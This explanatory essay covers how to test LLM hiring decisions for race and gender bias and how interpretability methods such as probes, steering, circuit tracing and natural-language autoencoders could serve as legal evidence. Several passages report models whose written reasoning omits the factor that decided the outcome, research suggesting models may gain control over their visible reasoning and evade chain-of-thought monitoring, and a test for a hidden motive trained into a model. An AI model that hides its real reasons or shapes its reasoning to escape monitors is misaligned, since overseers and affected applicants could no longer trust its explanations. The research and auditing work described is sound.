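*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.1 points. Every later model either favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, or showed no reliable difference. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model to favour men, while the later models either favoured women or showed no reliable difference. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no measurable gap by race or gender.

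This result is encouraging, but GPT-5.4-mini might not stay neutral in an employer's actual system. Gao and colleagues used a short prompt that asked for a one-word answer and did not describe the company's culture, and the models in the earlier experiments also looked fair under a simple prompt.

The direction of the gap also depends on what the model is asked. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, to estimate a salary. All five gave average estimates that were 1 to 3 percent higher for the male versions. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, reviews earlier work in which models mostly favoured women. It also cites a contrary finding that ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements when it judged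 candidates.

A general claim that language models favour women, or men, would therefore be of little use to a court deciding a particular case. The court would need a test of the employer's own model, with the prompt and question the employer used.

### The reasons a model writes

Many models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. Reading it is the easiest way to look for the reason a model rejected someone. In settings where decisions differed by race or gender, Karvonen and Marks searched these passages and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of either.

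The researchers then tested Claude 4 Sonnet, which developers had trained to reason at length. In the setting tested, it selected Black and female applicants for interviews at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, with no acknowledgment of this in its reasoning.

One of these résumés belonged to an IT specialist with a military background. The applicant got an interview when the name on the résumé was Tamika Williams. The model's explanation mentioned that her experience was all in government and that her résumé needed polish, but it described her skills as transferable. When the name was Todd Baker, the model rejected the same applicant for much the same weaknesses. Every weakness in Baker's explanation might be real, so he could not find the problem by checking the explanation against his résumé. He would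 need to see how the model had treated the same weaknesses in Williams's case.

The salary study gives similar evidence. Keita and colleagues changed only the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés. When assigned the role of an ordinary recruiter, three of the four models tested gave the male version a higher salary. But changing these details rarely made a significant difference to how often the models' written recommendations used words for warmth or drive. Someone who compared the recommendations by counting these words would usually have missed the difference in salary.

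Researchers measure this kind of omission more generally with planted hints. They ask a model a question, then repeat it with a hint at one answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Anthropic found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint in only 39 percent of the answers the hint had influenced. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another study, in which DeepSeek-R1 and two other reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason, but that study tested only hints that invited the model to agree with the user. Faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model, so an employer cannot use either result to estimate how often its own system leaves something out.

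Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason were generally more faithful, but not entirely.

The model's written reasoning is still worth keeping. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring a model's chain of thought can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. If an employer's log contains the sentence "she may soon take maternity leave", the applicant has excellent evidence that gender affected the decision, but a log that never mentions gender is only weak evidence that it played no part.

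The evidence from a model's written reasoning may become weaker still. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models whose initial training makes them better at predicting text can also solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. Further training by trial and reward, or on text written by other models, can give them more control over what the written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link between better text prediction and unwritten reasoning.

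The models in both hiring audits could screen a résumé with a one-word answer. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful in tasks that a model cannot do without it. In a task as easy as résumé screening, the model can write a plausible justification that leaves out the deciding factor.

### Changing the name and running the model again

Changing only the applicant's name in the prompt can show whether the name affects the result, without relying on the model's explanation of its own behavior. If a difference persists over repeated runs, it must come from the name. A single swap can mislead because many systems choose their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same prompt.

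Suppose an employer's model rejects an applicant, and she asks for a test of whether her name affected the decision. The employer runs her original résumé 100 times and gets 30 interviews, then runs it 100 times with a man's name and gets 45. If the name made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in only about 3 of 100 such tests. With only ten runs of each version, a result of 3 interviews versus 5 would provide almost no evidence that the name mattered.

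This test shows that her name lowered her chance of an interview from 45 to 30 percent. It cannot show that she would have got an interview as a man, because the model rejected the male version in most runs too. Selbst and Powles's argument from determinism does not help her, because even a full account of a system with random outputs can give only her chances.

Gao and colleagues removed most of this variation by setting the models to choose the most likely answer every time. A name can still tip a close decision for reasons unrelated to race. For example, it may be longer, or the software may split it into different fragments. Keita and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that the length of these fragments, the wording of the prompt and edits unrelated to identity can change results.

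In 953 of the 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted the White name and rejected the Black one. In 443 pairs it did the opposite. The difference of 510 pairs, divided by the total, gives the gap of 2.1 points. In all 953 cases, the rejected applicant could truthfully say that the other name would have got an interview. But if accidental effects of names help both groups equally often, and the model never favours an applicant for being Black, then about 443 of those rejections were accidents and race was the reason for only the other 510, or 54 percent.

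The remedy is to test her résumé with many names. If the model selects her for an interview with 30 of 50 White names but only 10 of 50 Black names, one unusual name can't explain the difference.

Deleting a line needs similar care. Removing "member, Society of Women Engineers" makes a résumé shorter and takes away an achievement, so the result might change even if the model ignores gender. It is better to replace the line with membership of a comparable society, as Karvonen and Marks did with the colleges. Keita and colleagues' male and female versions differed in descriptive phrases, such as "technical lead" and "people manager", as well as in names and pronouns, so they also tested the names and pronouns alone. Where these had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the salary gap.

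Searching for striking cases can also mislead an auditor. If she runs 1,000 résumés twice and keeps those where the answer changed, many will have changed by chance. She should choose cases with one set of runs and measure the effect with another. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a filtering method meant to make tests of this general kind more robust where random variation dominates.

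### Looking for gender inside the model

A name swap can show that a name mattered but not how the model processed it. When a model reads a résumé, it represents the text at each layer as a long list of numbers, its internal activity. To test whether this contains gender, a researcher can train a linear probe:

1. She runs many résumés through the model and records the activity *h* at one layer.
2. She labels each record with the gender that the résumé suggests.
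3. She fits a set of weights *w* and a constant *c* so that the sum below is positive for women and negative for men.
4. She tests the probe on résumés it has not seen.

$$s = w \cdot h + c$$

If the probe identifies gender correctly in 95 percent of the new résumés, some of that accuracy may come from memorising which first names go with which label. The score may therefore overstate how easy gender is to read from the activity. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang compare a probe to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

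They proposed a control task to measure that skill. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes two steps, which carry over easily to résumés. The researcher gives every first name a random label, say A or B, and then marks each résumé with the label of its name. The labels mean nothing, so a probe that learns them has supposedly done so by its own capacity. She then calculates what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, defines as selectivity:

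$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the control labels}$$

If the probe gets 95 percent on gender and 55 percent on the random labels, its selectivity is 40 points, and the model probably represents gender. If it instead gets 90 percent on the random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the 95 percent is weak evidence that the model represents gender. Hewitt and Liang found that, for identifying parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than more complex probes of similar accuracy.

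However, a high control score does not always discredit a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one type of probe scored 74 percent on a control task, although other tests suggested that it could learn little by itself. The paper's explanation is that the model's activity may already contain the information the control task needs. For example, if a model keeps track of first names, almost any probe could match them to random labels.

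The control should also fit the shortcut that the researcher is worried about. If most women in the sample are nurses and most men are engineers, a gender probe may be detecting occupation, so the researcher could shuffle the gender labels within each occupation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar control on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes there could have scored well just by detecting how far along the model was in its reasoning, so the study shuffled the labels among records from the same position. The real probes still clearly beat the controls.

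### Information present and information used

Even an excellent probe shows only that information about gender is present inside the model, not that it affects the decision. A model that processes "she/her" in an application will almost certainly encode gender, if only to produce the correct pronoun later in a phrase like "her experience".

Suppose the internal activity of each of two toy models consists of two numbers, *g* for gender (1 for a woman, −1 for a man) and *e* for experience. The employer interviews anyone who scores at least 2.2. Model A calculates the score as *e*, and Model B calculates it as *e* + 0.3*g*. A woman and a man both have *e* = 2.0.

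| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a gender probe | 100% | 100% |
| The woman | 2.0, rejected | 2.3, interviewed |
| The man | 2.0, rejected | 1.7, rejected |
| Either, with *g* set to 0 | 2.0, rejected | 2.0, rejected |

The probe cannot distinguish the models. Setting *g* to 0 can, because the woman's result changes in Model B and stays the same in Model A. This is an intervention, and Karvonen and Marks did something similar in the four open models. They calculated the average activity for texts about men and for texts about women, and did the same for Black and White people. The difference between two averages, after rescaling, gives a direction *u* in the model's activity. They also calculated the midpoint *m* between the two groups along that direction. Whenever the model processed a résumé, they moved its activity *v* to the midpoint and left the rest alone:

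$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - m)\,u$$

They did this for race and gender together, at every layer and every word fragment. With Meta's details in the prompt, Mistral's average racial gap fell from 11.6 points in favour of Black names to 0.6 points in favour of White names, and Gemma-3 12B's fell from 10.3 points to 0.2. The results for individual instructions were less consistent, and under one, Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points.

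This is good evidence that the models used something along these directions. Karvonen and Marks found the directions using separate, artificial texts, not the résumés. Removing the race direction, which they found with the help of names, also shrank the gap between the colleges. If that gap had come only from the colleges' prestige, removing the race direction should have changed it little.

The intervention did more than remove a preference, though. Here are the shares of applicants that two models chose under the instruction that discrimination is illegal:

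| Model | Names | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | White | 29.7% | 30.2% |
| | Black | 44.1% | 27.0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | White | 43.2% | 71.6% |
| | Black | 55.9% | 73.0% |

Mistral became fairer mainly by interviewing fewer applicants with Black names, whereas Gemma-3 12B interviewed many more applicants from both groups. Suppose Gemma rejected a White applicant before the edit but offers him an interview after it. Gemma may have rejected him because of his race, or the edit may have made the model more lenient. A researcher could check this by shifting the model's activity by the same amount in random directions and counting how many decisions change.

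If an intervention changes nothing, the model may still have used gender, because it could store the information in a form that one direction does not capture. Finding which parts of the model pass the information on requires other methods, such as attribution graphs. All these methods need access to the model's internals. An employer that rents a commercial model usually lacks that access, but it can still test the model by swapping applicants' names.

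### Proof about a group and proof about one applicant

Discrimination law recognises two kinds of claim that need different evidence. A claim of indirect discrimination in EU law, or disparate impact in American law, concerns a practice that looks neutral but puts a group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. It needs evidence about many decisions. A claim of direct discrimination, or disparate treatment, concerns someone treated worse because of race or gender. Group evidence can support this claim, but the applicant also has to connect it to her own case.

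Evidence about how software treats groups of applicants is useful in collective lawsuits. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large American companies use, must face class-action claims. The plaintiffs allege that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. A test with thousands of matched résumés could help either side, provided it used the software as employers had set it up. Real hiring records would also matter, because swapping the names on résumés cannot show that a requirement such as unbroken employment mostly excludes women.

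Even a large gap between groups may prove little about one applicant. When told that discrimination is illegal, Mistral rejected 156 of the 222 versions with White names. It chose 32 more of the versions with Black names, so at least 32 of those 156 rejections, or 21 percent, would have been interviews under the other name. A rejected White applicant who knows only this figure cannot show that he would probably have been interviewed under a Black name.

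A model may also reject some applicants because they have a Black name and an equal number because they have a White one, which leaves no average gap. An audit that compares only averages would not detect this, even though each of those applicants would have a good reason to object.

Contesting a decision therefore requires evidence about the applicant's own case. The best available evidence comes from repeatedly running the model on her résumé under many different names, with the exact prompt and model version that the employer used. The employer has to keep both, because adding one paragraph about company culture to the prompt was enough to create a gap. Group evidence is still useful earlier, since a known gap is a reason to run this test for everyone the model rejected.

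The test leaves open what remedy a rejected applicant should get. The man rejected by Model B can prove that a woman with his record would have got an interview, which should be strong evidence of direct discrimination. But the model would have rejected both of them with gender neutralised, so the employer may answer that a fair process would not have helped him. A reviewer who can only rerun the corrected model will reject him again, while one with the authority to read his application afresh can decide whether 2.2 was the right standard for someone with his experience.

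## Tracing one answer inside a language model

Swapping names on a résumé only tests a suspicion that somebody already has. An applicant who has no idea why a language model rejected her would need someone to trace the decision through the model. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method for doing this called circuit tracing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The researchers traced answers to sums, trivia and medical questions, not decisions about job applicants, but the method is meant to explain single outputs, which is what a claimant needs.

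### From a substitute model to a tested graph

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and processes them in a series of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a network of artificial neurons then processes the information at each token. Looking at individual neurons seldom helps, because one neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore work indirectly:

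1. They train a substitute for the neurons, built from units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as a place or a symptom. The substitute for Haiku had 30 million.
2. They fit the substitute to one prompt. They copy the original model's attention patterns and add a correction wherever the substitute's numbers differ from the original's, so that both give exactly the same output.
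3. They compute an attribution graph, which links the input, the active features, the corrections and one output token.
4. They prune the graph, keeping the parts that contribute most to the output.
5. They label the remaining features by hand and group those that play similar roles.
6. They test the graph on the original model by suppressing a group of features and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

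The second step is necessary because the substitute often doesn't match the original model. The best substitute for a smaller research model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, a set that excluded very easy ones.

In the graph, the contribution of a feature *s* to a later feature *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a* is the activity of *s* on this prompt and *w* is the weight of the connection. Suppose a hiring model has a feature for career gaps, with an activity of 3 on one résumé and a weight of 0.8 on a later feature that favours rejection. It contributes 2.4. A feature for missing certificates contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the total input to the later feature is 5, the other 1.6 might come from a correction. These contributions add up, like the points in SCHUFA's table.

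Unlike SCHUFA's table, which is the actual calculation, the graph describes a substitute for the model that might reach the same output by a different route. The tests on the original model therefore matter a great deal. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they saw the test results, which made it harder to adjust their explanation to fit them.

### How Haiku added 36 and 59

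Haiku correctly answered 95 when asked for the sum of 36 and 59. The graph showed two main paths. One estimated the answer, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits. It contained features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which means the sum must end in 5. The model combined the two results, "near 92" and "ends in 5", to get 95.

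To test this, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit, while its estimate of the sum's size stayed mostly intact. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The two paths are therefore real but don't account for the whole calculation.

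When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the 95 in that conversation and found the same kinds of features as before, with no sign of the schoolbook method. In their explanation, the model learned to write explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

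The written account would mislead a court about what the model did, but it would prove that 95 is correct, because anyone can check the working. The trace is much better evidence of what the model did. It also suggests what kind of mistake to expect. If the last-digit path failed, the answer would be about the right size but end in the wrong digit. But the trace cannot show that 95 is right, since a model could follow equally tidy paths to a wrong answer. With a rejected job application, the written account would lose its only advantage, because no standard method establishes who deserves an interview.

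A medical example is closer to a decision about a person. The researchers described to Haiku a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, her pregnancy and symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention, and these features led to the answer. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which fits the bile-duct and gallbladder disorders that the graph had shown as an alternative.

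A patient could use this trace to contest the result. If her file wrongly recorded her as pregnant, she would know that the error affected the most important input. But Lindsey and colleagues chose a textbook case with one obvious diagnosis. In a harder case, they found a more complicated graph, with many rules of thumb operating at once.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers can move on to another prompt when a graph is unreadable, but a claimant needs an explanation for the specific prompt that led to her rejection.

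The corrections are one reason for failure. Nobody can interpret them, and the graph doesn't show what causes them. The largest substitute for Haiku had an average reconstruction error of about 22 percent. For one deliberately scrambled request, the graph showed almost nothing but corrections at the scrambled words, so Ameisen and colleagues could not find out what had triggered the model's refusal. In the invented hiring example, a correction supplies 1.6 of the 5 points, or 32 percent, and the applicant's gender could be part of it.

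Pruning a graph removes more information. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, which is roughly the share of the important inputs that it accounts for. Pruning it to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70, and pruning it to 27 lowered it to 0.58. A court would probably prefer the smallest graph, which is the easiest to follow but omits the most.

The treatment of attention may be the worst problem for decisions about people. The graph takes the attention patterns as given and does not explain why the model attended to one part of the text and not another. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B of three. The graph showed little more than that the model chose B because features had marked the text beside B as relevant. It did not show how the model identified 1945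 as correct. An employer's prompt could easily have the same form, ending with "(A) interview" and "(B) reject", and a graph of the answer might then show almost nothing about the applicant.

The graphs also normally show only active features, but a decision can depend on a feature that stayed inactive. An applicant might be rejected because nothing on her résumé activated a feature for leadership. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing two similar prompts to find such features, but someone has to think of the right comparison, much as in a name swap.

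Labelling is unreliable too. When the researchers labelled the addition features from examples of text, they thought one responded to sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the mistake because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but nobody can test a résumé-screening model on every possible résumé.

The tests on the original model reduce these doubts but do not remove them. Across pairs of features, the influence in the graph correlated fairly strongly with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature (rank correlation 0.72), but predictions were much worse for effects many layers later. The test method also guarantees some agreement, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's output.

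Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can usually understand the overall picture in one or two hours, and needs more time for the tests. Anthropic said the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, and a résumé with a job description is much longer. Each graph also explains just one token. If a model writes 300 tokens of reasoning before it answers "reject", a graph of the last token may lead back mainly to that reasoning, and the expert would have to trace the important parts of it as well.

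Lindsey and colleagues warn against exaggerating how ready the method is for safety audits, because it could easily miss the computation that matters. For the same reason, an expert's failure to find a gender feature that contributes to a rejection is very weak evidence for the employer in court. The applicant has strong evidence if the expert does find one and suppressing it changes the answer.

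### Open tools and automatic labels

At first, only Anthropic could trace its models this way. Its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers set by training) anyone can download. The library, *circuit-tracer*, computes graphs, displays them and lets users change features to see the effect. Neuronpedia hosts a public version of the interface and describes replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

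The library works only if someone has already trained a substitute for the model. If an employer has retrained an open model on its own hiring records, the public substitute may fit the retrained model badly. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) needs no substitute because it traces the model's own neurons. It groups neurons that respond to the same parts of the input and push the output in the same direction. One language model then labels each group, and another tries to predict the group's behaviour from the label alone.

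When Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered questions about state capitals, the automatic labels predicted what a group of neurons responds to about as well as human labels did, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. The automatic labels were better at predicting a group's effect on the output (0.81 against 0.65). This kind of test is useful to a court because it measures whether a label describes the neurons or merely sounds convincing.

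In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tried a simpler method: they had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from a few examples of text and then sort the descriptions into groups. They used 100 questions like "the capital of the state containing Dallas", where the model being studied must get from Dallas to Texas before it can reach Austin. The method found a group for the middle step in 97 of them. Suppressing the features in these groups made the correct answer less likely. The labelling cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a larger one.

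Automated labelling could replace an hour or two of a researcher's work, but Patel and colleagues tested it on a single small model and mostly on easy questions. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier researchers had found, so a court that wanted to know how a model added 36 and 59 would still need a person to label the graph. Neither project explains how a model forms its attention patterns, so the graphs remain incomplete even if labelling them takes less work.

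### Descriptions of internal activity in words

Other researchers have tried to do without graphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model to turn its internal activity into a few paragraphs of English. The first copy receives the activity at one token and writes a description. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activity. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate, measured by

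$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here *h* is the original activity, *ĥ* is the reconstruction, and *h̄* is the average activity over many texts. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

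The method helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker even before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led them to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. A job applicant who suspects that a model guessed her nationality from her phrasing would want this kind of evidence.

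The descriptions also contain invented details, such as a "white jacket" that appeared nowhere in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises reading them for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims, and confirming anything important by other means. In one test, an automated auditor had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded only 12 to 15 percent of the time with these descriptions, compared with less than 3 percent with other tools.

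A description can be false even when its reconstruction score is high. Denamganaï (2026) proves this in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Suppose the first copy always wrote "low income" when the activity represented high debt, and "high debt" when it represented low income. If the second copy learned to reverse the swap, the score would stay the same, but an applicant who read the description would dispute the wrong figure.

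Denamganaï also tested published systems for two open models, using about 95 conversations for each. A language model judge had to pick the true account of a conversation from false ones that differed in a detail or two. A score of 0 percent meant the judge did no better than it did with mismatched evidence, and 100 percent meant a perfect ranking. The judge scored 12 percent for one model and about 25 percent for the other when it had only the descriptions, compared with 92 to 100 percent when it had the conversation itself.

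Another of these tests, which used planted hints, is more like a discrimination claim. The judge had to say which answers a hint had caused. A probe could detect this in the internal activity, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Systems for larger models may do better, but on this evidence, a description that doesn't mention gender is no reason to think gender played no part.

An expert could ask about gender directly using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). But *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of such free-text answers are too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts after further training. If an employer's expert supplied the oracle,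 the applicant's side should first test it on cases where gender is known to be present.

### What an expert needs to trace a deployed decision

The Anthropic researchers had the model, wrote the prompts and could repeat everything. For a decision made last year in an employer's hiring system, an expert would need:

- the model's weights, which an employer that rents a model over the internet never receives
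- the exact version and settings, because developers update models, and a graph of the new version would explain a decision that nobody made
- the full prompt, including hidden instructions, the résumé as the software converted it to text, and any documents the system retrieved, such as notes on the vacancy
- everything the model wrote before the decision, since each token depends on the earlier ones
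- the probabilities of the possible answers and the one that the system drew

The last item matters when the system draws its answers at random. If "reject" had a probability of 70 percent, a graph could help explain why rejection was the more likely answer, but not why the draw produced a rejection for this applicant.

The employer must also keep these records until someone needs them. Once the postponed high-risk rules of the EU AI Act apply, Article 26 will require deployers to keep their systems' logs for at least six months. That may be enough for a prompt complaint to the employer, but not for a lawsuit, which can take years, as the Austrian credit cases did. The log is of little use for a trace if the developer has deleted the version of the model that produced the answer.

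A prompt can contain a person's whole career history, and the GDPR limits how long organisations may keep personal data, so they should not keep every record forever. A sensible compromise would be to keep the records until the deadline for bringing a claim has passed, and to keep the prompt, the output and the model version for longer if someone contests the decision.

### Who could do it, and under what secrecy

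If the employer runs an unmodified open-weight model and hands over the prompt and settings, the applicant's own expert could trace the answer. This is the best situation for the applicant, because her expert needs no permission to look inside the model.

Only the developer of a closed model has its weights, and sometimes only the developer has the tools to study it. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that the original Oracle Lens, which describes a model's internal activity in phrases, relies on an oracle for Claude Haiku 4.5 that is not public. The researchers used a version for an open model instead. An expert working for a rejected applicant could not switch models this way, because a trace of another model would not explain the applicant's rejection.

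A court could appoint an expert, as the Vienna court did for CK. But the trade-secret procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires the controller to submit the protected information, and an employer that rents a model doesn't have the weights. The court would need the developer's cooperation, or the power to compel it, and the developer may be in another country. The most workable arrangement is probably for the expert to run the tests on the developer's computers, under a duty of confidentiality, and leave the weights there. The applicant could then see the labelled graph, the test results and her own file, with other people's data removed.

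She should also have some influence over the labels. One expert might call a feature "career break" and another "mother returning to work", and only the second label suggests discrimination. Both sides' experts could label the features separately, before either sees the results of suppressing them.

A trace would be a poor place to start in most disputes. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler tools can test a hypothesis about a model once someone has one, and argue that their method is most useful for finding hypotheses. If a graph suggests that a line about parental leave led to the rejection, the expert can test this by replacing the line, as one would a name, and rerunning the original model. The applicant could then show a judge the results without asking anyone to trust the graph.

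### Complaints about the training data

Training-data attribution estimates how much particular training examples influenced an output. The direct method is to retrain the model without an example and compare the results, but this takes far too much computation for a large model. Researchers therefore use approximations such as influence functions, which estimate what would change if one example counted slightly more or less in training. Suppose an employer trained its model on 50,000 past decisions, and the model rejected a woman who had taken parental leave. If the examples that most influenced her rejection were old rejections of other women who had taken leave, she could argue that the employer should not have trained the model on those decisions. Someone whose own records were among them could also object to their use. But the estimate would not show which parts of the applicant's résumé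 the model used, or whether it would have selected her for an interview if she had not taken leave.
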